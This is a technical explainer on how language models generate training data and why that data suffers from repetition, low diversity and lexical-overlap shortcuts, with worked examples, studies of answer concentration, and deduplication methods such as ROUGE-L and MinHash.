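# Failure modes of LLM-generated training data: repetition, low diversity and lexical-overlap shortcuts

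## How language models are used to write training data

Synthetic training data is text that a program produces to train a machine-learning model. Most supervised models learn from pairs, such as a film review and the word "positive", an instruction and a good answer, or a search query and the document that satisfies it. People can write these pairs, but it takes time and money. Since about 2022, developers have increasingly had a large language model write them instead. They send it a request in plain English, collect thousands or millions of replies, and train a second model on them. The language model that writes the examples is called the generator, and the model that learns from them, which is often far smaller, is called the trained model.

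Low cost is much of the appeal of generated training data. The survey *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025) cites an estimate that 3,000 sentences labelled as positive or negative cost 221 to 300 US dollars and take about 1,000 minutes with human labellers, compared with 14.37 dollars and 46 minutes with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The GPT-3 data was worse for training, however. A classifier trained on 6,000 of its sentences reached 76% accuracy, while one trained on 3,000 human-labelled sentences reached 88%. The survey also lists other motives, such as privacy, since a hospital that cannot share its clinical notes may be able to share invented ones. The generator no longer has to be large. *Bekko Embedding* (2026) describes a search model whose developers produced about 120 million training pairs with a query-writing model of only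 1.7 billion parameters.

### From prompt to trained model

Generating training data starts with a prompt, usually a fixed template with a slot that a script fills differently each time. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction, while a few-shot prompt also includes some worked examples. The model imitates the format of these examples and often many of their other features.

Sampling comes next. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

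$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The sampler then draws one token according to these probabilities. $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$, the model's probabilities are unchanged. If one token is twice as likely as another at $T = 1$, it is four times as likely at $T = 0.5$. At $T = 0$, the sampler always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always produces the same text. This is called greedy decoding. Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 0.9.

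Looser sampling makes generated text more varied but less likely to match its intended label. *ZeroGen* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2022) measured both effects on generated film reviews. When greedy decoding was replaced with nucleus sampling, a score for how much the reviews overlapped with one another fell from 0.92 to 0.15. The share of reviews that matched their intended label also fell, from 99.7% to 82.5%, as judged by a classifier trained on real reviews.

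A script filters out exact duplicates and replies in the wrong format, and often applies a quality test. This removes some of the flaws in the generated data. A model is then trained on the remaining text just as it would be on human-written data, so it can learn any regularities the generator left there.

### Three kinds of prompt

The simplest set-up starts from the answer. A developer who wants a sentiment classifier picks a label at random, puts it into a template and lets the generator complete the text. Ye and colleagues used this prompt:

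> The movie review in positive sentiment is: "

One study used GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to generate 200,000 examples per task, and trained DistilBERT, which has 66 million, on them. DistilBERT then classified 84.3% of real film reviews correctly, more than the 80.6% GPT2-XL got when asked for the label directly. DistilBERT got 87.2% when trained on 25,000 human-labelled reviews instead.

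Developers of chat assistants need instructions rather than labelled sentences, and there the usual starting point is a handful of seeds. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, wrote 175 tasks by hand and showed GPT-3 eight at a time, under the line:

> Come up with a series of tasks:

Self-Instruct prompted GPT-3 with a numbered list of eight tasks and an empty ninth entry, and GPT-3 continued the list. Six of the eight tasks were written by people and two came from GPT-3's earlier output. A new instruction joined the task pool only if its ROUGE-L score against every instruction already there was below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures overlap by the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The pool grew to 52,445 instructions. In a hand check of 200 examples, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 54% of the examples were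 right in every part. Training on its own output still raised GPT-3's score on unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, about a point below an OpenAI model trained on human annotations.

When GPT-3 wrote the input before the label in that project, its inputs tended to fit one label. For a task about detecting grammatical errors, for example, it mostly wrote grammatical sentences. The team switched to generating the label first for classification tasks, as in the film-review prompt above.

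The third set-up starts from a document that already exists. The developer pastes in the text and adds an instruction, in this case the zero-shot version from Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Promptagator*:

> Read the passage and generate a query.

A language model writes a query for a passage, and the two together make one training pair for a search system. This method is attractive because documents are plentiful and real queries are scarce.

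### InPars and Promptagator

A retriever is a model that ranks documents by their relevance to a query. Retrievers commonly convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in Promptagator), so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The search system computes the document embeddings in advance. When a query arrives, the system computes its embedding and finds the nearest document embeddings, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Many systems then pass the top few hundred results to a reranker, a slower model that takes the query and a document together as input.

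In *InPars*, Bonifacio, Abonizio and colleagues (2022) trained a reranker this way. They drew 100,000 documents from a collection, showed a mid-sized GPT-3 model three example pairs followed by each new document, and had it write one question per document at temperature 0, for a total of $100 to $300. They kept only the 10,000 questions to which GPT-3 had given the highest average log-probability per token. On MS MARCO, a large set of real questions from the Bing search engine, skipping this filter lowered the reranker's score by four points on a 100-point scale.

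They also tried a prompt that labelled ordinary MS MARCO questions as "bad" and longer hand-written ones as "good", to get GPT-3 to write questions that needed the whole document. This prompt produced more specific questions, and they used it for the collections other than MS MARCO. On questions about Wikipedia, their largest reranker, trained on generated questions, scored 0.513 in nDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well a system orders its top ten results. BM25, the standard formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query, scored 0.329. The same reranker trained on about 530,000 human-annotated MS MARCO examples scored 0.633, so training on generated questions closed a bit more than half of the gap between BM25 and the reranker trained on human annotations.

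Dai and colleagues at Google trained the retriever itself. They argued mainly that "relevant" means different things in different tasks. One collection pairs a claim with evidence for or against it, while another pairs an argument with its counter-argument, so a generator needs a few examples of the task in its prompt. They included up to eight examples, sampled up to a million documents per collection and generated eight queries for each document at temperature 0.7.

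They filtered the generated pairs by training a first retriever on all of them, running each query through it, and keeping the query only if the document it was written from ranked first. The discarded queries were mostly too general or contained details that the document did not. Filtering improved results on 8 of 11 datasets and raised nDCG@10 by an average of 2.5 points (on the 0-to-100 scale). The final retriever averaged 47.8, compared with 41.8 for BM25 and 46.2 for ColBERT v2, a more elaborate system trained on about 500,000 human-labelled examples.

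Later papers have kept this recipe but changed parts of it. *InPars-v2* (2023) replaced the probability filter with a reranker that picks the best pairs. *Study on LLMs for Promptagator-Style Dense Retriever Training* (2025) examined whether open models can replace Google's proprietary 137-billion-parameter generator. *PIXELRAG* (2026) applied the same idea to screenshots of web pages, using a language model to write a question whose answer appears in the image.

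Some developers have the model write the documents too, instead of starting from existing ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 brainstorm a list of search tasks and then, for each task, write a query, a matching document and a misleading one in a single reply. They made 500,000 examples this way, some with the older GPT-3.5.

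### How a retriever learns from pairs

A retriever cannot learn from matching pairs alone. If training only pulled each query towards its document, the network could place every text at the same point and be done. It also needs negatives, documents that do not answer the query. The usual objective is a contrastive loss, InfoNCE, given here in the form that Wang and colleagues used for their embedding model:

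$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(h_q, h_{d^+})/\tau)}{\exp(\cos(h_q, h_{d^+})/\tau) + \sum_{n \in N} \exp(\cos(h_q, h_n)/\tau)}$$

Here $q$ is the query, $d^+$ is its matching document (the positive), and $N$ is the set of negatives $n$. An embedding is written $h$, so $h_q$ is the query's embedding, and cos is cosine similarity. The temperature $\tau$, which is unrelated to the temperature used in sampling text, controls how sharply the loss reacts to small differences in similarity; the team set it to 0.02. The fraction is the positive's share of the total score. The loss approaches 0 as that share approaches 1 and grows as the share shrinks. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss.

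The choice of negatives strongly affects how much the network learns. For example, suppose the positive has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the query and there is only one negative. If the negative's similarity to the query is 0.30, the loss is about 0.00000000001 and the network learns almost nothing. If its similarity is 0.79, the loss is 0.47.

Most negatives require no extra work to collect, because every other document in a training batch can serve as an "in-batch negative" for a given query. Dai and colleagues used batches of about 6,000 pairs for most collections. They reduced the batch size to 128 for collections with fewer than 50,000 documents, because a larger batch would contain several documents that answered the same query, and the loss would treat the extra ones as wrong.

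In-batch negatives are mostly easy, like the one at 0.30. Hard negatives look relevant but aren't. Bonifacio and colleagues ran each generated question through BM25 and picked a random document from the top 1,000 as the negative. Newer pipelines search with an embedding model and take the closest candidates, which makes them more likely to pick a document that answers the query. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) addresses this by discarding any candidate whose similarity to the query reaches 95% of the positive's. The *PIXELRAG* pipeline has a language model try to answer the query from each candidate, and drops the candidate if the answer is correct. A generator can also write hard negatives, as GPT-4 did above, though this causes other problems.

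### Three faults in one small batch

Take an invented case. A city library wants a search box for its help pages. Its visitors ask about borrowing, fees, membership cards, and the printers and computers. A developer has a generator write both queries and documents, and the first six pairs come out like this:

| | Query | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How do I renew a borrowed book online? | Log in, open the list of loans and press "extend" to keep an item three more weeks. |
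| 2 | Can I get a novel that someone else has out? | Place a hold on any title that is on loan; staff will email you once it comes back. |
| 3 | What is the late fee for overdue DVDs after seven days? | The late fee for overdue DVDs after seven days is two euros. |
| 4 | Can I prolong a library book from home? | Sign in, go to your current loans and choose "extend"; the item is yours for three weeks longer. |
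| 5 | How many things may I take home at once? | Adult members can borrow up to twelve titles. |
| 6 | lost my card | Report a missing membership pass at the front desk; a replacement costs three euros. |

Each pair looks fine by itself, but pairs 1 and 4 are near-duplicates. Both explain how to extend a loan through the website, in different words, so a filter for exact repeats keeps them both, and the developer has paid for two examples but effectively received one. Worse, if they land in the same training batch, document 4 counts as a negative for query 1, even though it answers that query well. Real runs also produce repeats, even when every prompt contains a different document. The largest GPT-3 model that Bonifacio and colleagues tried produced 93,200 unique questions, presumably out of the usual 100,000.

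None of the questions in the table are about the printers or the computers. Six pairs are too few to prove anything, but if the next six thousand also omit these subjects, the library will get a retriever trained without any examples of something visitors ask about every day. No filter that inspects pairs one at a time can catch this omission, because no individual pair is bad.

The question about DVDs has six content words (late, fee, overdue, DVDs, seven, days), and all six appear in its document. A real visitor might type "brought a film back a week after it was due, how much". Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *IR2*, found the same kind of overlap when they reran the Promptagator recipe with GPT-4. The queries often contained an implausible number of details from the document and mirrored its phrasing and structure. A retriever can do well on such pairs by matching phrases. The round-trip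 filter is unlikely to remove them, because a query that repeats its document's words will usually retrieve that document first.

### Why this is not model collapse

A better-known concern about synthetic data is model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) used this term in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* for what happens when each model trains on the output of the one before it. Early on, a model loses the rare parts of the original data. Later, its output bears little resemblance to that data and often varies much less.

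The simplest version of the mechanism needs only a finite sample. If an event has probability $q$ and the next model learns from $M$ samples, the chance that the event is missing from all of them is $(1-q)^M$, which is roughly 37% for $q = 1/M$. The next model then gives the missing event probability zero, and it never comes back without fresh real data. After enough generations, only one outcome is left. The team also fine-tuned a small language model on encyclopedia text, then fine-tuned each later model on the output of the one before it. Performance fell over the generations, but only slightly when they mixed 10% of the original data back in at every generation.

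Later work has narrowed the conditions under which model collapse is a threat. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, counted eight different definitions of model collapse and argued that the most alarming results assume that developers delete all earlier data after each round, which they do not. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) likewise summarises the evidence as showing that degradation can grow without bound if new data replaces the old, but stays bounded if new data is added to it. However, *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that some models can collapse badly even when the old data is kept.

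One generator wrote the library's six pairs in one round, and nobody retrained it, so none of this applies to them. Mode collapse, which is easily confused with model collapse, means that a generator gives most of its probability to a few of the many acceptable outputs. A single model can do this from its first use. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (Lingo and Chhajer, 2026) uses "cross-batch mode collapse" for the loss of variety when a developer prompts one model repeatedly without showing it its earlier output. Surface cues can also arise in one round. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a retriever learned to recognise freshly generated negatives by their style.

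The difference matters because keeping the old data, the best-known protection against model collapse, does not change what a generator returns to the next prompt. *Self-Instruct* falls between the two cases. Two of the eight example instructions in each prompt were ones GPT-3 had written itself, so patterns in its output could reinforce themselves, but its weights did not change until the dataset was finished.

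## Why the same prompt keeps returning the same answers

A script that sends one prompt a thousand times makes a thousand independent draws. The model that answers request 700 has no record of the first 699, so nothing steers it away from ideas it has already used. How many different ideas come back depends only on how the model spreads its probability over them. As with the rare events in model collapse, $n$ draws all miss an idea of probability $p_i$ with chance $(1-p_i)^n$, so the expected number of distinct ideas is

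$$E[D] = \sum_i \left(1-(1-p_i)^n\right)$$

Suppose a generator could write 1,000 different questions for the library's help pages, and the developer asks for one question 1,000 times. In the best case, all the questions are equally likely. Each then has a 37% chance of never appearing, and the developer can expect about 632 distinct questions. Now suppose 50 of the questions account for 80% of the probability. Each of these will almost certainly appear, about 16 times on average. The other 950 share the remaining 20%, so each has only a 19% chance of appearing, and about 180 of them do, for a total of about 230 distinct questions. Getting 632 from this second distribution would take roughly 4,500 requests.

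An LLM's answers to the same prompt can be concentrated on very few options. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 separate requests for a travel destination produced only two different destinations.

### Oak, hammer, serendipity

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measured how often models give the same answers to very simple requests. It ran 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", eight times each on 105 models at a requested temperature of 1. For the tree prompt, 95% of the answers were "oak". "Pick a word" allowed any word, yet 46% of the replies were "serendipity". The most common answer made up at least 80% of replies in 28 of the 96 categories, and 58% in the median category.

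These pooled figures combine agreement between models with repetition within each model. A developer who uses a single generator cares mostly about the repetition, which is severe. Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional model in the census, gave about 1.2 different answers on average in eight tries. GPT-6.1 Sol gave about 1.7. At the other end, Microsoft's small Phi-4 model gave about five, though some of its unusual answers were wrong, such as "barometer" when asked for a type of weather.

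Word frequency alone does not explain the repetition. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it accounted for 4 of 828 vegetable answers, while "carrot" accounted for 92%. The top answer averaged 63% of replies, compared with the 12% expected if the models had drawn from the same answers in proportion to word frequency.

The models' answers were more concentrated than those of US undergraduates in 18 of the 20 categories that Parikh could compare with published norms. The students listed members of each category around 2004, and the first one each student wrote counts as their answer. The models' top answer took 69% of replies on average, compared with 36% for the students' top answer. Oak was the first tree for 31% of the students. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of them and came up 3 times in 828 model answers. The tasks differed, since the students wrote lists and each model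 wrote one word. But US undergraduates are a narrow group, and a broader sample of people would probably have varied more.

Banning the most common answer has a limited effect because the models also share a second choice. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, it was mustard 91% of the time, and when they named an inventor other than Edison, it was Tesla 95% of the time. Requests for something unusual also mostly produce the same few answers. Across 44 models, 44% of the "unusual" fruits were durians and 34% were rambutans. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, found the same pattern in 44,782 stories by 20 models, where names such as Elara and Elias recur. Banning lists of names shifted the repetition to new names and more than halved the share of characters whose names appear in civil registries.

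Newer models don't reliably give less conventional answers. Parikh measured how surprising each model's answers were given the other models' answers, in bits, where one extra bit means the answers were half as likely. GPT models fell from 2.06 bits (GPT-3.5) to 1.24 (GPT-6.1 Sol), and Gemini, Grok and Qwen models also became more conventional. Claude models followed the same trend until Opus 4.5, which scored 1.00, and then partly reversed it: Claude Opus 5 scored 1.67 and Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98, although Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 stayed near the bottom. DeepSeek's models went up and down. When Parikh compared models of similar size, there was no clear trend across all six companies.

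Setting a temperature in a script may have no effect on how varied the answers are. When Parikh reran the prompts at a requested temperature of 0, which should remove nearly all variation, 47 of the 105 services returned as much variation as before, including every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5. Reasoning before the answer also matters. Of the 25 models that let the user switch it off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

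### What counts as the same answer?

Repetition in one-word answers can be measured by counting exact matches. Training examples are usually sentences or paragraphs, which rarely match exactly, so researchers compare their embeddings instead. It is much harder to decide how similar two embeddings must be to count as repetition, and the best-known result in this area has this problem.

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that users had sent to chatbots and had dozens of models answer some of them 50 times each. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. In the paper's main example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the answers seemed to form two clusters, one describing time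 as a river and the other as a weaver. The paper warns that this convergence could make human thought more uniform.

The original study compared 0.8 with the similarity of answers to different requests, which is typically between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that any sensible pair of answers to the same request would score higher than that, because they share a topic, a vocabulary and usually a format. To measure how similar such answers are when they express different ideas, the team sorted the original answers by idea in two ways, using a language model that read the text and an algorithm that clustered the embeddings. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 under the first method and 0.72 under the second, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Two answers can therefore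 count as convergent even when they express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor.

The correction shrinks the effect but does not remove it. In one of the original experiments, 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, still about two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The time metaphors were also concentrated. Schaeffer and colleagues found the river in 90% of the original team's answers they could check and weaving in about 3%. One dominant metaphor with a long tail of rare ones is arguably a worse kind of concentration than two clusters.

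There is still no human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, but nobody knows how many would do so if 2,000 people answered the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with crowd workers but dropped it because they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions. Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026, after the critique appeared. They now acknowledge that answers to different requests are not a matched baseline, and they have softened their claim about two clusters.

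The critique weakens the claim about long answers more than the general case for concentration. Parikh needed no similarity threshold and had a human reference, though only for single words. The dispute also matters for checking a generated dataset. All the library's help questions will look alike next to film reviews, so a similarity score means little until it has been measured on pairs of library questions that ask different things.

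### Where the favourites come from

Developers build a chat model in stages. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, which can continue a text but hasn't been specifically trained to answer requests. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers. In preference training, which usually follows, people or other models compare or score answers, and the model shifts towards the kind that was rated higher. Many recent models are also trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths.

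Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, traced the problem to the raters. Psychologists have long found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters carry this typicality bias into their judgements, the reward that a model learns from is a mixture:

$$R(y) = U(y) + \alpha \log P_0(y) + c$$

Here $R(y)$ is the reward for an answer $y$ to a given prompt, and $U(y)$ is how good the answer really is. The base model's probability for the answer, $P_0(y)$, is a proxy for its familiarity, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $c$ is noise that depends only on the prompt.

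Preference training raises the reward while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model close to the base model. The best solution to this trade-off has a known form:

$$P(y) \propto P_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Here $P(y)$ is the finished model's probability for the answer. Substituting the biased reward turns the familiarity term into an extra power of $P_0$. The noise term is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels, leaving

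$$P(y) \propto P_0(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{U(y)/\beta}, \quad \text{where } \gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$$

For example, the base model might give two equally good jokes probabilities of 60% and 40%. Their true rewards are equal, so only the exponent $\gamma$ changes the split. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma$ is 5. The first joke then has weight $0.6^5 = 0.078$ and the second has $0.4^5 = 0.010$, which normalize to 88% and 12%. With no bias, the split would stay at 60 to 40. A 50 to 50 split would stay even however strong the bias was, because this mechanism can only enlarge a preference that the base model already has.

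The effect is like sampling whole answers at a temperature of 0.2. Raising the temperature afterwards does not cleanly reverse it, because that makes every word choice more random, even where only one word fits.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. The answer more probable under a base model tended to get a higher score for helpfulness, with $\alpha$ estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. This is decent evidence that raters favor predictable text, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable. The regression also doesn't measure how much of the repetition in a finished model comes from this bias.

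Published checkpoints from each training stage let researchers measure more directly where diversity is lost. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks from successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and measured how far apart the answers' embeddings were. Zhang and colleagues had run a similar test on poems by Tülu 3, another open model. The table gives the share of the base model's diversity left after each stage.

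| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | 38% | 34% | 38% | Karouzos and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% | Karouzos and colleagues |
| Tülu 3 70B (poems) | 46% | 24% | – | Zhang and colleagues |

In every row, including the one from the team that blamed the raters, the largest loss comes at supervised fine-tuning, before raters compare any answers. Parikh found the same with one-word answers. In a larger Olmo model, the share of answers that matched the most popular choice across all models rose from 23% in the base version to 54% after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages hardly changed it.

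Supervised fine-tuning does not have to reduce a model's diversity. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) fine-tuned four chat models on people's answers to social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the human respondents. With enough human answers to learn from, all four came close to the human rate. The content of the training examples seems to matter a great deal. Olmo 3 Think, which lost diversity, learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by just two other models. Olmo 3 Instruct started from the Think model, trained on a broader mix of sources, and recovered part of the lost diversity.

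Generated training data is one reason generators repeat themselves, and a few favourite answers have been linked to specific training data. Parikh asked the larger Olmo base model to pick a word 199 times and never got "serendipity". After supervised fine-tuning, it was the top answer, at 14%. The fine-tuning data includes a simulated tool that returns random words, and the word it returned most often was "serendipity". Parikh points out that this is only a correlation. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a similar case, in which other researchers traced stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's training data.

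However, "serendipity" looks like an exception, because most favourites are already present in the base model. When Parikh had base models rank about six popular answers per category, they put the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, and fine-tuning did not raise that share. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) concluded from controlled fine-tuning experiments that the fine-tuning data could reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it. They could also make a base model repeat itself like a chat model through prompting alone. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) describes how, on random-choice tasks, a base model's behaviour depends on the wording of the prompt, supervised fine-tuning settles the model on one of those behaviours, and preference training then makes its most likely answers even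 more likely.

The two accounts are compatible. Pretraining makes some answers more likely than others, supervised fine-tuning makes the model settle on the likely ones, and preference training can make those answers more likely still, in the way the algebra describes. The checkpoints show when diversity is lost but not why, and they somewhat overstate the first drop, because some of a base model's raw continuations aren't answers at all. They also come from a few open models, so applying the findings to Claude or GPT is a guess.

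Versions of Olmo 3 that skipped the early stages and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but a judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. The judge preferred the fully trained versions' stories to the base model's over 97% of the time.

### Asking for several answers at once

A developer who pays to use another company's model cannot retrain it but can change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy called verbalized sampling, in which the developer asks for several answers in one reply, each with a probability. Their example is "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". The developer can also ask only for unlikely answers, such as those with a probability below 0.10.

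The proposed explanation is that sharpening favors the most typical reply to whatever the prompt asks for. A request for one joke therefore tends to return the most typical joke, while a request for a spread of jokes tends to return a varied set. The stated probabilities are also generated text, but they can be informative. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed the US states with probabilities, the numbers closely followed how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. In the travel experiment, a single request of this kind returned about 35 destinations.

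On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling raised embedding diversity to 1.6 to 2.1 times that of ordinary requests. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), human judges rated pairs of jokes 3.01 with verbalized sampling, up from 1.83 with ordinary requests. Asking for five jokes without probabilities yielded a rating of 2.93.

In the most relevant test for training data, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition maths questions under several kinds of prompt. A third model wrote the solutions, and the team fine-tuned three small Qwen models on each set. The table shows accuracy on three maths benchmarks, averaged over all combinations.

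| How the generator got its request | Accuracy of the trained models |
|---|---|
| No generated data (models before fine-tuning) | 32.8% |
| One question per request | 30.6% |
| Five questions per request | 34.3% |
| Five questions with probabilities | 36.1% |
| Five with probabilities, then five more in the same conversation | 37.5% |

Training on the questions from ordinary requests made the models worse than no training at all. In the most extreme case, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 40.7% without the training, 34.5% after training on GPT-4.1's ordinary questions, and 45.5% after training on the same number of questions that GPT-4.1 wrote when prompted to include probabilities.

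Asking for five questions at once, without probabilities, accounts for 3.7 of the 5.5 points that the basic form of verbalized sampling gains over ordinary requests. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), an independent comparison, tested both kinds of prompt on questions with many valid answers and found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for a list, or worse. With up to 100 answers per question, stating probabilities raised the coverage score of a small Llama model from 92.4% to 93.8% and lowered GPT-4o's from 92.8% to 87.2%. Listing valid answers is easier than writing maths problems, so this result doesn't refute the earlier one, but it suggests that a developer should try the plain list first.

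Rewording a request for a single answer also has some effect. Jiang and colleagues had originally concluded that the fix had to come from training, because a sampling method meant to increase diversity had barely helped. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that this method had never been shown to increase diversity, and tested five new wordings of the metaphor request on 15 models and 12 topics. All five raised embedding diversity in most comparisons. The best told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the strongest wordings, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, and many more answers became too obscure to classify. Some of the added diversity was probably in the wording, which adds little to a dataset. Karouzos and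 colleagues found the same pattern in Olmo 3, whose later versions used more varied words than the base model but said more similar things.

Verbalized sampling has since become an ordinary tool in data generation. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email assistants, required rewrites of the same messages in different styles. Requesting one rewrite at a time kept producing the same stock opening, so the pipeline requests six candidates at once, each with a different framing, and favors the one whose opening words are least common among the rewrites already kept. In the fiction study, leaving the characters' names blank and then asking for several sets of names with probabilities made two characters 89% less likely, on average, to share a name.

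The last step in the email pipeline, the count of openings already kept, tracks repetition across requests, which verbalized sampling alone can't do. Answers within one reply differ because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context. The next request starts without that context, so the arithmetic of independent draws applies again, now to whole lists. Zhang and colleagues found that quality drops when a single reply has to hold too many answers, so a sizable dataset needs many requests, and near-duplicates can build up between them.

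## Near-duplicate examples and how to filter or prevent them

Near-duplicates become more common the longer a run goes on. Since every request is an independent draw, the supply of ideas that the generator hasn't yet produced keeps shrinking. If idea $i$ has probability $p_i$, the chance that a request returns a new idea after $n$ earlier requests is

$$\sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)^n$$

Suppose the library has 1,000 possible help questions, and the model picks from the same 50 of them 80% of the time. The chance that the next question is new falls to 36% after 100 requests, 16% after 1,000 and 7% after 5,000. By then, the developer pays for about 14 questions to get one new one.

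### How much generators repeat themselves

Lingo and Chhajer had GPT-5-mini write 200 batches of five ideas without showing it any earlier output. Their collapse rate is the share of ideas in the last 50 batches whose cosine similarity to an idea from the first 50 is above 0.85. In one run per subject, the rate was 4% for sustainable packaging, 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 34% for exam questions in introductory biology and computer science. Introductory courses cover a fairly fixed set of facts, so there are probably fewer distinct questions to ask. The rate understates repetition because it doesn't count late ideas that repeat only each other or ideas from the middle of the run.

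Gandhi, Gala and colleagues (2024), in *Better Synthetic Data by Retrieving and Transforming Existing Datasets*, compared examples that a language model wrote from scratch with examples from their own system, DataTune. DataTune finds a public dataset on a related subject and has a language model rewrite each row to fit the new task, so every request starts from different material. On three of five tasks, more than half of the from-scratch examples were near-duplicates, judged by word overlap, while DataTune's examples had almost none. On the other two tasks, DataTune reduced diversity, and in one of those, a set of medical questions in Russian, it produced examples in the wrong language.

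In one large clinical corpus, the amount of duplication depended heavily on the format of the request. For *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?*, Lazem and Teahan (2026) examined what a 70-billion-parameter model had written about 167,034 patients. They found that 64% of the free text repeated strings the model had already produced. Some of this repetition is legitimate, since many patients take the same medicine. Within the same pipeline, duplicates made up 71% of the text in the recommendations but almost none in the clinical summaries, where the model wrote one free-form passage per patient.

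### Filters that compare wording

The simplest filter removes exact copies. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, computes a hash of each example and drops any example whose hash matches an earlier one. A hash is a short code that changes completely if a single character changes. This filter takes almost no compute, but it misses copies that differ by even one word.

The next step is to measure how much wording two examples share. *Self-Instruct* (Wang et al.) does this using ROUGE-L, with a cut-off of 0.7. The two near-duplicate questions from the library's batch are "How do I renew a borrowed book online?" and "Can I prolong a library book from home?" The longest sequence of words they share in the same order is "I", "a", "book", which is three of the eight words in each question. Their ROUGE-L is therefore 3/8, or about 0.38, which is below the cut-off, so the filter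 keeps both.

A lower cut-off would catch more paraphrases but also remove examples that only share a format. Gandhi and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.7 for most tasks, but raised it to 0.8 for Python snippets and 0.9 for long passages about the timing of events.

Comparing every pair also becomes slow as a dataset grows. The 52,445 instructions in *Self-Instruct* form about 1.4 billion pairs, and a million examples form 500 billion. MinHash, the standard method for large datasets, avoids most of these comparisons. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes a typical version, which cuts each text into overlapping runs of five characters, called shingles. The similarity of two texts is their Jaccard score $J$, the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles across both.

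Instead of comparing the shingles directly, the script applies 112 hash functions to them and keeps the smallest value from each function. Two texts get the same smallest value from a given function with probability $J$, so the share of the 112 values that agree is an estimate of $J$. The script then splits the values into 14 bands of eight and compares only texts that match on a whole band, which happens with probability

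$$1-(1-J^8)^{14}$$

This probability is 92% for $J = 0.8$ but only 5% for $J = 0.5$. Finally, the script groups all pairs with an estimated similarity of at least 0.8 and keeps one text from each group. The two library questions share 2 of 65 shingles, both from the word "book", so their score is 0.03 and the script will almost certainly not compare them.

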